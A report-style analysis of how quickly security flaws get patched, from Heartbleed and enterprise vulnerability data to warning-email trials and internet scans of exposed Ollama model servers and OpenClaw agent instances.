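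The first scan took place two days after the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues estimate from the server software and encryption features in use that between 24% and 55% of sites were vulnerable at the time of the announcement. If so, roughly half to four-fifths of those sites were fixed within 48 hours. Eight weeks later, 27% of the sites found vulnerable in the first scan were still vulnerable, which by the same estimate is between 6% and 13% of the sites vulnerable at the announcement. The 500 most popular sites were all safe within two days.

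The scanner also had a bug that recorded a server as safe when the connection timed out. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that this mislabeled 6.5% to 10.5% of hosts. The error did not depend on which server they scanned, so it lowers the whole curve without changing its shape much. However, one "safe" result was not enough to conclude that anyone had fixed a particular server.

Repair of a different OpenSSL flaw had a much longer tail. In 2008, researchers discovered that the version in Debian, a variant of Linux, had been choosing secret keys from only a few hundred thousand possibilities, so attackers could try them all. Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 servers daily, and 30% of those with weak keys still had them after six months. According to Nappa and colleagues' summary, repair was fastest in the first 30 days, and much of the slow decline afterward happened because certificates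 expired. A certificate vouches for a server's key, and the operator has to renew it regularly. Many weak keys therefore disappeared through routine renewal, and their operators may never have reacted to the flaw.

Durumeric and colleagues compared Heartbleed patching with the replacement of Debian keys and found that the patching was somewhat faster. Since one company may run many servers, they grouped servers that presented the same certificate and counted a group as fixed only when all of its servers were safe. The comparison starts 8.7 days after each announcement, so it leaves out the first days, when Heartbleed patching was fastest. This probably explains why Nappa and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that more than half of the servers affected by Heartbleed were still vulnerable after three months. Given the scans, that can't be true of all affected servers, but it could be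 true of the groups still vulnerable on the ninth day.

The Debian flaw also required more work to fix than Heartbleed. Installing a new library did not replace existing weak keys, so operators had to create a new key and obtain a new certificate. With Heartbleed, a new certificate was a precaution in case someone had already stolen the key. Of the sites vulnerable to Heartbleed on 9 April, 73% had installed the software fix within about a month, but only 10% had a new certificate, and 14% of the sites with new certificates had kept the old key. Fewer than 9% of the vulnerable sites had therefore replaced both the key and the certificate, as the Debian flaw required.

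Attacks can restart patching after it has slowed. A wave of patching came two weeks after the first Code Red outbreak in 2001, when the worm began to spread again. Rescorla found two waves after an OpenSSL flaw in 2002, one when the flaw became public and one when a worm started to exploit it. Nappa and colleagues saw the same pattern with a Flash flaw in 2011. After 43 days, 86% of computers were still vulnerable, and patching then picked up again, ten days after a surge of attacks. Simple models of the tail don't allow for such a jump in the hazard, so a curve fitted to the weeks before an attack would overestimate how many deployments stay vulnerable after it.

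### Known exploited flaws in company networks

The largest recent data set concerns companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Qualys, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, analysed 1.01 billion records of these vulnerabilities for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Each record describes one vulnerability on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the share still unfixed at several times after CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue. Each year in the table runs from November to October.

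| Days after listing | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

The 2022 column is hard to compare with the others because the catalogue was new that year. Patching then improved until 2024 and got worse in 2025. Some of the decline came from before the listing. Qualys counts flaws fixed before the listing as closed on day 0, and companies fixed a smaller share of them that early in 2025 than in 2024. Patching after the listing also slowed. Of the records still open on day 0, 34% were still open after 28 days in 2024 and 41% in 2025.

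Qualys attributes the decline to volume. The number of records grew from 296 million to 527 million in a year, and over four years it grew much faster than the number of companies. Later detection may also have contributed. In the first week after a scanner first found a flaw on a machine, companies acted about as quickly in 2025 as in 2024. The share still open seven days after detection rose by only 1.9 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points when measured from the listing.

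The 9% tail for 2025 is less certain than the figure for day 28. Qualys reports that 47.3 million records were open on day 364 and 47.1 million at the end of observation. But a flaw that CISA listed in October 2025 had at most about seven months of history when Qualys published these figures in spring 2026. The curve therefore seems to count every record still open at the end of observation as open on day 364. The 2024 figures have less of this problem because Qualys watched long enough to see companies close 4.4 million of the 15.1 million records that were open on day 364, which left 10.7 million open at the end.

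Between day 280 and day 364, the 2025 curve fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Qualys concludes that companies have practically stopped working on these flaws and calls them "structural residue". But the curve may have flattened only because observation ended. Qualys warns that flaws from late in the year have a short history and thinks this makes the tail look slightly better than it is, but judging by its own totals, it seems to make the tail look worse.

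Even within one publication, the share of flaws still open after 90 days depends on which flaws are counted. Qualys reports 12% in an earlier chapter on critical flaws in calendar year 2025, compared with 21% here.

### Nine days and 43 days

For 2025, Qualys gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure, the same as in 2024. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 43 days for full resolution, up from 32. Both figures are for flaws listed in CISA's catalogue.

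Qualys calculates its median only from closed records, but this explains little of the gap. Companies closed 91% of the 2025 records, so about 45% of all records closed within nine days of detection. Since 40% had closed by day seven, the half-life of all records, including open ones, was around 11 days.

The main difference is the unit. A record at Qualys closes when one machine gets the fix, while Verizon measures the time until an organisation has fixed a flaw completely, so the slowest machine determines the result. Suppose a flaw affects 14 machines in a company, and each has a 91.1% chance of getting the fix, independently of the others. The chance that all 14 get it is

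$$0.911^{14} \approx 0.27$$

Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws. The times also fit. If each of the 14 machines has a constant hazard and a half-life of nine days, the median time until the last one gets the fix is 39 days.

The close match is partly luck. Machines in one company are not independent, their patching times have a longer tail than an exponential distribution, and Verizon also uses data from other companies. But the example shows that the same set of machines can easily produce both 91% and 26%, or both nine days and about six weeks.

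Verizon's median probably also leaves out flaws that have not been fully patched. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) quotes the full report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations and gives 43 days as the median time for a vulnerability to be "fully patched by detection". Since only 26% of flaws reached that point, 43 days is almost certainly the median for those flaws alone. The median for all flaws would be much longer, and it may not be possible to calculate yet.

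Tenable, which also sells security tools and contributed to Verizon's report, found much worse results than Qualys did. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (Tenable, 2026) groups the catalogued flaws by type of product. In nearly every group, more than half of the affected machines lacked the fix on average. Software development tools did worst, followed by virtualisation software and tools for managing computers remotely. Tenable's chart gives small and large groups of products the same space, whereas in Qualys's data a flaw on a million machines counts a thousand times as much as a flaw on a thousand. If companies patch their most widespread software fastest, the share of machines with the fix will be much higher in Qualys's count.

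### Whether human patching has a speed limit

In each of the four years, between 58% and 64% of the records were still open seven days after detection. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon thinks these data may be the first measurement of a "speed of light" for patching, a theoretical limit for any process that depends on human decisions and approvals. Qualys, Abbasi's employer, goes further and compares the first-week figure to a physical constraint. It proposes automated patching, which it sells, as the solution.

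Heartbleed is a counterexample. Its fix usually depended on an administrator, but at least half of the vulnerable popular sites had it within two days. An average over thousands of companies cannot show a limit on patching speed, because some of them patch much faster than the average. The figure describes how fast companies usually patch when a flaw is one of many.

Companies had not reached a fixed limit on patching in 2024, because they closed about 70% more records in the first week after detection in 2025. They closed about 42% of 296 million records (123 million) in 2024 and about 40% of 527 million (210 million) in 2025. Had they still closed only 123 million in 2025, the share would have fallen to about 23%.

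Update schedules would explain a stable share better. Microsoft, for example, releases its security updates on a fixed day each month. A company that installs each release two weeks later closes the same share of its records in the first week, however many flaws the release repairs. More records need not mean more work, since one update can close dozens of them on each machine. If this explanation is right, a company could also close records faster without new technology by shortening its schedule.

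There is independent evidence that automation speeds up patching. Nappa and colleagues cite a study of 300 million Windows Update users, 80% of whom received a new patch within 24 hours. The study excluded computers whose owners or administrators had turned off automatic updates, as companies often do. Qualys's advice may therefore be sound for machines that can safely update themselves, even though its data do not establish a limit on patching speed.

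### One month or five

Empirical Security reports a half-life of 159 days, and Cyentia reports one of about a month. Both figures come from *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of studies that Cyentia produced with Kenna Security, a company that collected vulnerability data from its corporate customers. The 159-day figure is from the second volume, and most of the charts in Cyentia's later summary are from the fifth.

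The most visible difference is that the shorter figure covers only active machines. If a company scraps a laptop, or the laptop stops connecting to the network, its vulnerabilities can stay open in the records forever. Excluding such machines shortens the half-life even if no one patches faster. The starting point may also matter, since Empirical Security counts from today rather than from each patch's release. The customers and their equipment probably changed between the two volumes too. The published summaries do not show how much each difference contributes.

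Empirical Security also gives a mean time to fix of 183 days, which is too short to describe the same population as the 159-day half-life. With a constant hazard, that half-life implies a mean of 229 days, and a long tail would raise the mean further. The 183-day figure must exclude findings that were still open when the data were collected, or at least the time they stayed open afterward.

The type of equipment makes a larger difference than any of this. Cyentia found a half-life of 36 days for vulnerabilities on Microsoft systems and 369 days for those on network devices. It distinguishes systems that take patches automatically and with little preparation, such as recent versions of Windows, from those that need testing and manual work. Qualys also found slow patching of network equipment. The median time to closure was about 230 days for two flaws, one in Cisco's IOS XE operating system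 and one in F5 products, even though attackers were already exploiting both.

When groups differ this much, the overall half-life depends heavily on their mix. Under the simplifying assumption that each group has a constant hazard, a company with 10% of its vulnerabilities on network devices and the rest on Microsoft systems has a half-life of 41 days. With an even split, the half-life is about 95 days, although neither group is patched more slowly.

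The severity of a flaw seems to affect how quickly firms fix it less than one would hope. Vulnerabilities are commonly rated for severity from 0 to 10, and in Cyentia's data firms fixed those rated 3 or lower fastest, while those rated 10 were among the slowest to be fixed. This may be only because severe flaws are more common on equipment that is hard to update.

*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, followed the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018. It found that 57% used software with severe known vulnerabilities even though a secure version was available. This figure measures prevalence, so it can't be converted into a half-life. It also counts organisations, not servers, so a firm with one outdated server may count the same as a firm that never updates anything.

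The study also found that the cost of an update influenced whether organisations installed it. Whether the software ran on a cloud platform and whether the new version was a small change or a major overhaul also played important roles. These factors could help explain why the curve for one program can differ so much between releases. However, the observable characteristics of organisations and updates left most of the variation unexplained, and the paper suggests that policy should take account of how attentive different organisations are. In survival analysis, this unexplained variation is evidence for frailty, although unmeasured differences between updates could account for part of it.

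### How far the measurements agree

The patching curves in these studies are more alike in shape than in speed. With a constant hazard, fixing 90% of deployments takes 3.3 times as long as fixing half. For Chrome it took 16 times as long. In the Qualys data for 2024, half of the records had closed about 11 days after listing and 90% after roughly 160 days, a ratio of about 15. The ratio for 2025 is similar, but it depends on the doubtful end of that curve. Word's ratio is 10, and would probably be higher if more of its clusters had reached 90%. The software and users differ widely, but in every case the next 40% took many times as long as the first half.

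The ranking of update channels by speed is also fairly consistent. Windows Update and Chrome reach most active copies within days or weeks, programs that prompt the user take months, and network devices can take a year. Wireshark is the extreme case. Its users had to install every new version by hand, and even for flaws from 2008, fewer than half of the vulnerable copies had a fix by the end of 2012.

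But half-lives can vary even within the same channel. Three of the events in these studies involved OpenSSL on internet servers, where administrators mostly had to apply fixes themselves. Rescorla's curve for the 2002 flaw had a half-life of 6.3 days. Heartbleed's was less than two days from the announcement, at least among popular sites. With the Debian keys, 30% of the affected servers were still vulnerable after half a year, because the fix required a new key and certificate as well as new software.

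## Experiments and interviews on what makes administrators update

Half-lives for the same kind of server can range from days to months, and observation alone rarely shows why, because the flaws, the operators and the publicity all differ. An experiment can hold these constant. In several trials, researchers warned randomly chosen operators about a flaw on their machines and compared them with operators who received no warning. Interviews with administrators help explain why so many who receive a warning do nothing.

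### The Heartbleed trial

Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, patching had almost stopped. Durumeric and colleagues took the machines that were still vulnerable in a scan of the whole internet and looked up an email contact for each in WHOIS, the public register of who holds an internet address. They excluded embedded devices, which administrators probably could not patch yet, and two organisations that did not manage the machines registered to them, which left about 150,000 machines. They randomly split the contacts into two groups of about 2,300 each. On 28 April 2014, they emailed each contact in the first group a list of their vulnerable machines and a link to a repair guide. They did the same for the second group on 7 May, so that group served as the control for the nine days between.

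After 24 hours, 20.6% of the notified contacts had begun to patch, compared with 10.8% of the others. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The paper's headline result, a 47% increase in patching, is the relative difference between the eight-day figures. The absolute difference is 12.7 percentage points, most of which appeared on the first day. The email roughly doubled the hazard of starting to patch in the first 24 hours and raised it by a little over a third during the following week.

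These percentages count contacts, who had more than 30 machines each on average. A contact counted as having patched once one of their machines was safe. Individual machines became safe much more slowly. Between scans on 24 April and 1 May, only 0.36% of the vulnerable servers that the researchers could match and test became safe, though that comparison includes embedded devices and many machines whose operators had received no email.

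The trial also had no control group after 7 May. Both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks of their emails, so the email may only have made people patch sooner, without persuading anyone who would never have patched otherwise.

All seventeen operators who answered a short survey had known about Heartbleed and had already acted on it. Most often, they explained that they did not directly control the remaining machines or that their own scans had missed them. The list of addresses was probably more useful to them than the warning. But they were a small group who had replied warmly to the first email, so they may not be typical.

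### Emails that do not arrive or do not persuade

Heartbleed was unusually famous. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested warnings about three less famous problems: industrial control systems reachable from the public internet, firewalls that left services exposed over IPv6, and servers that attackers were using to flood others with traffic. Operators could mostly fix these by changing settings, without installing a patch. The trial varied who received the warning, how long it was and what language it was written in.

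A detailed email sent directly to the network's own contact worked best. Li (2019), in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*, reports that after two weeks the share of contacts who had fixed at least one machine was 2.4 times the control group's share for firewalls and three times for control systems. The firewall comparison is weaker because its control was operators' behaviour in the weeks before the emails. Even with the best version of the email, at most 18% of contacts acted, about 11 percentage points more than without an email, and most of those fixed only some of their machines. No version had a significant effect on the servers used in floods, whose operators had already received several rounds of warnings from others.

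Asking the US government's computer emergency team to pass on the warnings had no measurable effect, and one national team said it had never received them. Translating the firewall emails into German and Dutch seemed to make them less effective. Some recipients suspected phishing when an American university wrote to them in their own language.

The effect was also brief. By the fifth day, operators with firewall problems were acting no faster than the control group. A month after the first emails, the researchers wrote again to a random half of the contacts who had received the detailed version and done nothing, but the second email made no difference.

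Many warnings never reach anyone. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about flawed websites, most of which ran the publishing program WordPress, and could confirm that only 2,064 (5.8%) had arrived. Owners who read a report fixed the site about 40% of the time. According to the paper's *Errata Slip*, writing to the address in WHOIS increased the number of repaired WordPress sites by 13.8% over the control group, whose owners were not notified. The absolute difference was only 3.2 percentage points, with 26.5% of the sites in the WHOIS group safe by the end of the trial, compared with 23.3% in the control group.

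*Didn't You Hear Me?* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2018) tested six kinds of email on the owners of more than 24,000 sites. Some of the sites publicly exposed their source code, and others ran an outdated version of WordPress. After six weeks, owners had fixed about 24% of the sites that exposed source code, compared with 13% in the control group. For WordPress the figures were 17% and 14%, and only one of the six emails did significantly better than no email. Neither a cryptographic signature proving who sent the message nor a friendlier tone reliably helped.

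Spam filters were part of the problem. One version of the email contained an image to detect when somebody opened it, which loaded for 10% of the sites that used Google's mail service and for 37% or more of the others. Distrust was another part, and one recipient "had to google you to know it was not phishing". The researchers also spent about 60 hours trying letters, phone calls, web forms, social media and hand-picked email addresses for 364 sites that had not reacted, which led to 19 repairs.

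The two kinds of site differed most in how many owners fixed the problem once the warning reached them. Among owners who opened the full report, about three quarters of those with exposed source code fixed it, compared with only 36% of those with outdated WordPress sites. WordPress had been able to update itself since 2013, so the sites still outdated in 2017 probably belonged to people who had switched updates off or stopped looking after the site, which is another example of the mixing effect.

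### Silent updates and prompts

Automatic updating avoids the need to persuade anyone. *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (Duebendorfer and Frei, 2009) used Google's server logs to compare Chrome with three other browsers. The table gives each browser's best result among its four most recent releases.

| Browser | How it updated in 2009 | Active users on the new version after 21 days |
|---|---|---|
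| Chrome | Installed updates without asking | 97% |
| Firefox | Downloaded the update, then asked the user to accept it | 85% |
| Safari | Through Apple's system updates | 53% |
| Opera | Sent the user to a website to install the browser again | 24% |

This comparison is observational: people chose their own browser, and Opera users may have differed from Chrome users in other ways. Duebendorfer also worked for Google, which makes Chrome. Still, the ranking is consistent with what happened with Firefox, Flash and Reader, whose users patched faster after each program switched to silent updates. The gap between Chrome and Opera is also so large that differences between users probably don't explain all of it.

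Despite Chrome's silent updates, Firefox was ahead for the first five days, probably because it asked users to restart, whereas Chrome waited until they closed the browser and did not remind them. Prompting seems to have helped early on, and silent installation later. Duebendorfer and Frei suggest combining the two by installing the update silently and then asking for a restart.

Safari 3.1.1 reached 53% of users in three weeks, but version 3.2.1 reached only 33%. Duebendorfer and Frei attribute the difference to a new requirement for a recent version of Apple's operating system. Some operators of a model server could similarly stay on an old release if the new one needs a newer graphics driver.

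### Why administrators wait

Administrators can also let their servers update automatically, but many choose not to. For *Keepers of the Machines* (2019), Li, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 102 administrators in the United States and interviewed 17. They recruited participants mainly online and at a professional conference, so the numbers may not hold for administrators in general.

Of the 102 administrators, 97 said that they regularly installed security updates, so neglect does not explain the delays in this group. These administrators gave security updates a high priority and often delayed them on purpose, whereas in Saichev and Sornette's queueing theory, people are late because the update has the lowest priority.

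The administrators' main worry was that an update would break something. Of the 98 who answered the question, 96 had dealt with a faulty update, and 42 encountered one at least every few rounds of updating. One interviewee said, "Production machines, they don't get updates." Most of the others tested updates first. The most common method was to install the update on a few less important machines, wait for complaints, and then move on to the next group. One administrator let updates run on unimportant machines for more than a month. Public-facing servers, which are exposed to attackers, were often updated last.

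Administrators first had to find out that an update existed. They typically followed five kinds of sources, such as security advisories, vendor emails and online forums, and some complained that most of what they read did not apply to their machines. They also had to find a time when a restart would not disrupt anyone.

Management could delay updates or speed them up. One administrator expected to be fired for installing updates before convincing management, and another blamed most delays on managers who did not approve the work. But a third worked under a policy that set deadlines of 5, 10 or 30 days, depending on severity.

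When an update caused trouble, 48 of the survey respondents uninstalled it and 35 went back to a backup, which usually brings back the flaw the update fixed.

### When the update changes a model

The people in these studies ran web servers, industrial equipment, websites and office computers, so applying the results to AI deployments is an inference. It is safest for the software around a model. Someone who runs a model server has to hear about a new release, check that it works with everything else on the machine, and restart a service that other people are using. All the reasons for delay given in the interviews apply here. Testing can be fairly simple, because the updated server should load the same model and return the same kind of answers as before.

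If the fix is a new set of weights, testing and the fear of breakage become much stronger reasons to wait. New weights can change any answer the model gives, so the operator has to evaluate the model again on its tasks. Problems are also harder to notice, because a model that has started to refuse legitimate requests or format its answers differently may produce no error message, which is what six of the 17 interviewees checked for after an update. Several administrators in the study wanted security fixes without new features, but that may not be possible with a model, since further training can change much more than the weakness it is meant to remove. If the old file is still on the disk, the operator can also reload it within minutes, which brings back the flaw.

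Management approval may also take longer if staff outside the technical team have a stake in the model's output. Administrators of hosted models should find out about a fix more easily, because the provider has an account for every customer and can force a decision by setting a retirement date. The developer of a downloadable model may have no list of who runs it, and would then have to look for contact details, like the researchers who searched WHOIS for an address.

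### How much exposure each measure could remove

A rough calculation shows how differently these measures affect the curve. Under the earlier curve, $30/(30+t)$, which has a half-life of 30 days, the average deployment is vulnerable for 77 days of the first year.

If every operator tests the fix for two weeks before doing anything else, the whole curve moves 14 days to the right. On day 14, all deployments are still vulnerable, compared with 68% without the tests. After a year the shares are almost the same (7.9% and 7.6%), but the average exposure has risen to 90 days. Shorter tests would therefore reduce exposure a lot but hardly change the tail.

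A warning email has a smaller effect. If an email on day 21 causes a tenth of the remaining operators to patch at once and then has no further influence, every later point on the curve is a tenth lower, and the average exposure falls by six days. Six days is a generous estimate because the gain of 11 percentage points in the best trial included contacts who fixed only one of their machines, and some people who respond to an email would have patched soon anyway.

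Automatic updates speed up patching from the first day. If a random quarter of the deployments received the fix automatically within a day, average exposure would fall by about 19 days and the share still vulnerable after a year would drop to 5.7%. Operators who turn on automatic updates probably already patch faster than average, so the actual reduction would be smaller, especially among the deployments that stay vulnerable longest.

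The plateau is the hardest part of the survival curve to lower. The Heartbleed survey suggests that a list of forgotten machines could help, but no trial followed an unwarned control group for long enough to test this. In *Tell Me You Fixed It*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) studied the more forceful approach of quarantining a vulnerable machine until its owner has fixed it. Quarantine can cut off attackers even if the owner never installs the fix, but it requires somebody who controls the machine's connection. The provider of a hosted model has that control, but the developer of downloadable weights does not.

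## Internet scans of AI servers and agent frameworks

Most of the direct evidence on unpatched AI software comes from internet scans. A scanner contacts millions of public addresses, records which ones respond as a particular program would, and sometimes reads a version number from the reply. Security companies have scanned for the model server Ollama and for OpenClaw, an agent framework that became popular in early 2026. Both have had serious flaws whose fix dates are known. But nearly every company published only a single count, which measures prevalence and can't be read as a point on a survival curve.

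### A flaw from 2024

The cloud security company Wiz reported a serious flaw in Ollama to its maintainers on 5 May 2024. According to Wiz's *Probllama*, the maintainers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it as version 0.1.34 on 8 May. Operators had almost seven weeks to update before Wiz made the flaw public on 24 June.

In February 2026, the scanning service LeakIX found 12,269 Ollama servers that anyone could use without a password. Roughly 1,000 of them, or 8%, still had the 2024 flaw about 21 months after the fix, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*.

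Ollama grew quickly in those 21 months, and many of the servers that LeakIX found probably started with a version that never had the flaw, so the scan doesn't show that operators patched the other 92%. If 1,000 servers were vulnerable on the day of the fix and nobody ever patched them, the addition of 11,269 newer servers without the flaw would bring the vulnerable share to 8%.

If every original server stays online, the prevalence $P(t)$ is related to the survival function by

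$$P(t) = \frac{V_0\,S(t) + L(t)}{N(t)}$$

where $V_0$ is the number of servers that were vulnerable on the day of the fix, $L(t)$ is the number of vulnerable servers that appeared later, and $N(t)$ is the number of all servers in the scan. Servers can join the vulnerable group late if somebody installs an old container image, follows a tutorial that names an old version, or opens a previously private server to the internet. LeakIX's figures give $N$ and the whole numerator, about 1,000. They do not give $V_0$ or $L$, and without both there is no way to calculate $S$.

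Wiz comes closest to supplying $V_0$, the starting count of vulnerable servers, but it reports only that "a large number" of exposed servers ran a vulnerable version on 10 June 2024. Its figure of over 1,000 covers all exposed servers, whatever their version. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical RCE Flaw in Ollama AI Platform* (2024) mistakenly gives that figure as the number of unpatched servers. Anyone who used it as $V_0$ would find 1,000 vulnerable servers in both 2024 and 2026, and might conclude that nobody had patched.

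The table shows what LeakIX's count would imply for different values of $V_0$ and $L$. The half-lives assume a constant hazard over 640 days.

| Vulnerable servers on 8 May 2024 | If all 1,000 date from before the fix | If only 200 of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 80% still vulnerable, half-life 1,990 days | 16%, 242 days |
| 2,000 | 50%, 640 days | 10%, 193 days |
| 5,000 | 20%, 276 days | 4%, 138 days |
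| 20,000 | 5%, 148 days | 1%, 96 days |

The same scan is therefore consistent with a half-life of three months or of more than five years. A heavy tail makes the range even wider. With a curve of the form $c/(c+t)$, where $c$ is the half-life, the 1% in the last row implies a half-life of less than a week, and the 80% in the first row implies seven years.

The upper rows of the table fit Wiz's count best, unless its scan missed most of the servers. The longest half-life is hard to believe because it requires nearly all of the original servers to have stayed online and unpatched for 21 months, and Ollama servers come and go quickly. This turnover also affects the other rows. If owners had shut down many of the original servers, the survivors would come from a smaller group, and patching would have been slower than the table suggests.

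### A fix without a label

Operators could not tell that the fix for Ollama's next famous flaw was important. The security company Cyera reported on 2 February 2026 that strangers could read data from an Ollama server's memory, including users' prompts and passwords for other services. According to Hartmann's *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (2026), Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on 24 February. The release notes listed support for new models, better memory use and web search, but no security fix.

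According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), its researcher warned Ollama on 26 February that users would not know the update was urgent. Ollama had asked the researcher to apply separately for a CVE number, the identifier public databases use for a flaw. The researcher applied on 2 March to MITRE, which runs the numbering system, and still had no number on 26 April. Another authorised body, Echo, then assigned one within two days. Cyera published its findings on 2 May, 67 days after the release.

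These dates may be off by a few days. Cyera's timeline dates Ollama's proposed fix to 25 February, a day after the release date Hartmann gives, and includes an entry for 29 February, which did not exist in 2026. It also dates the CVE record's publication to 1 May, whereas the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) gives 4 May.

Hartmann points out that security tools that rely on the public databases could not flag the vulnerability for about two months. Administrators who follow advisories, as most of those in Li and Rogers' survey did, had no advisory to read either. During that time, only people who wanted the new features or updated routinely installed the fix. If half of all operators routinely update within 100 days, 63% of the servers that predated the fix were still vulnerable when Cyera published. If half update within 30 days, the figure is 21%.

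A survival curve that starts on 24 February would probably fall slowly for 67 days and then much faster, as the curves for ordinary software did when attacks prompted people to resume patching. A curve that starts on 2 May would leave out the slow decline, even though the new code was already public during that time.

Releasing a fix quietly helps only if most copies update automatically, so that they are patched before attackers learn from a security label where to look. Many Ollama servers clearly do not update automatically. Cyera's account does not show that Ollama meant to hide the flaw, since Ollama agreed to a separate application for a CVE number.

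Ollama for Windows installs updates automatically, but on 29 April the Polish computer emergency team disclosed two flaws in its updater. Hartmann wrote on 12 May that the developers had fixed both in the source code but had not yet released a version with the fixes. Until they did, the safest course was to turn off automatic downloads. An operator who does this and forgets to turn them back on will be slow to receive every later fix.

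Frequent releases, however, can shorten the time vulnerable servers stay in service. Ollama had reached version 0.40.16 by 9 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026). Anyone who has upgraded since February to run a new model also has the fix for the memory leak, even if they didn't know about the leak.

### 300,000 reachable servers

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet but doesn't say how many ran a version older than 0.17.1. SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* describes all 300,000 as vulnerable. The true number must be lower, because some operators had updated and others had first installed Ollama after February.

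Other counts suggest that even the number of reachable servers depends heavily on the method. Censys, which scans the whole internet, reports in *Ollama Drama* that it found 21,100 Ollama hosts on a single day in 2025 and was highly confident about 10,600 of them. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and Censys, counted 175,108 addresses where Ollama appeared at any time over 293 days. Malware Patrol's *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* reports over 14,000 servers from a single scan.

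| Source | Period | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiz | by June 2024 | exposed servers | over 1,000 |
| Malware Patrol | probably mid-2025 | publicly accessible servers | over 14,000 |
| Censys | one day, about September 2025 | hosts | 21,100 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days, mostly in 2025 | addresses seen at least once | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | servers without a password | 12,269 |
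| Cyera | May 2026 | internet-facing servers | about 300,000 |

A count that accumulates over months includes servers that have since disappeared and counts a server again whenever its address changes. Cyera's figure may be such a count, since it is 24 times LeakIX's count from three months earlier. Search engines for internet devices have the same problem. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) took 353,211 services that run or support language models from one such search engine, FOFA, and found that only 63,243 (17.9%) were reachable. If Cyera's 300,000 came from a similar index with the same proportion of reachable servers, about 54,000 would be reachable.

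A large share of these servers could be running an outdated version. In a sample of 4,400 servers, Malware Patrol found only about 7% on the latest release. The most common version, 0.5.7, ran on 13%, and four versions between 0.5.7 and 0.5.12 together accounted for 38%. Many of their operators probably installed Ollama in early 2025 to try the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and then did not update it. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1 was on 38% of the sampled servers.

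All the versions that Malware Patrol lists by share are newer than 0.1.34, so they don't have the flaw from 2024, but they are older than 0.17.1, so they do have the memory leak. The sample suggests that operators rarely update, but it is too old to show how many servers were vulnerable in May 2026.

### OpenClaw eleven days after a fix

OpenClaw is an assistant that runs continuously and can execute commands, use its owner's accounts and send messages. Its developers released version 2026.1.29 on 29 January 2026. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that this release fixed three serious flaws, and runZero's *Latest OpenClaw vulnerability* confirms that the most prominent one affects all earlier versions.

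A scan published on 9 February by the security rating company SecurityScorecard found 28,663 addresses with an exposed control panel, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). The company had flagged 12,812 of them as vulnerable to remote code execution, which means an attacker could run programs on the machine.

Neither SiliconANGLE nor Techzine explains how SecurityScorecard decided which instances to flag as vulnerable. Both connect the result with outdated versions, so a flag probably means that the panel looked older than the fix from outside. It is unlikely that anyone tested whether an attack would work. SecurityScorecard also linked 1,493 instances to "known vulnerabilities". Because it counted 12,812 instances as vulnerable, the smaller figure presumably refers to something else, such as records of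 earlier flaws at the same addresses.

It is also unclear which total to use when calculating the share of flagged instances. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses. The number of flagged instances is 32% of the instance count and 45% of the address count. Techzine adds that only 23,505 instances had an active control panel, which would make the share 55%. SecurityScorecard's own figure for the exploitable share is 63%, which matches none of these. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* attributes two more figures to the same team, 15,200 vulnerable instances and 42,900 addresses. Dividing 15,200 by the 24,034 instances the team found in its first search gives 63%, but this may be a coincidence.

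None of these percentages is a value of $S(11)$, because the population was growing too fast. MITRE (2026) records that a researcher found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels on 25 January, four days before the fix. Although that was not a full count, it suggests that many of the machines in SecurityScorecard's scan had been online for only a few days. Part of the apparent growth came from a change of method. SecurityScorecard first searched for the control panel's title and later for its icon, which raised the count from 24,034 to 40,214 during the study.

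*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports over 500,000 internet-facing instances and more than 15,000 that attackers could directly exploit, or about 3%. The 15,000 is so close to February's 15,200 that it is probably the same count, set beside a much larger and more recent total. The drop from 45% in February to 3% is therefore probably not evidence of a real decline.

### Old names and old versions

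OpenClaw changed its name twice within a few days, and each copy's control panel shows which name it uses. In *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care*, Rao reports that 39.5% of the panels had the original name, Clawdbot, 38.5% had Moltbot, adopted on 27 January, and 22% had OpenClaw, adopted on 29 or 30 January. Rao treats the old names as a sign of old versions, which would mean that 78% of the panels were out of date.

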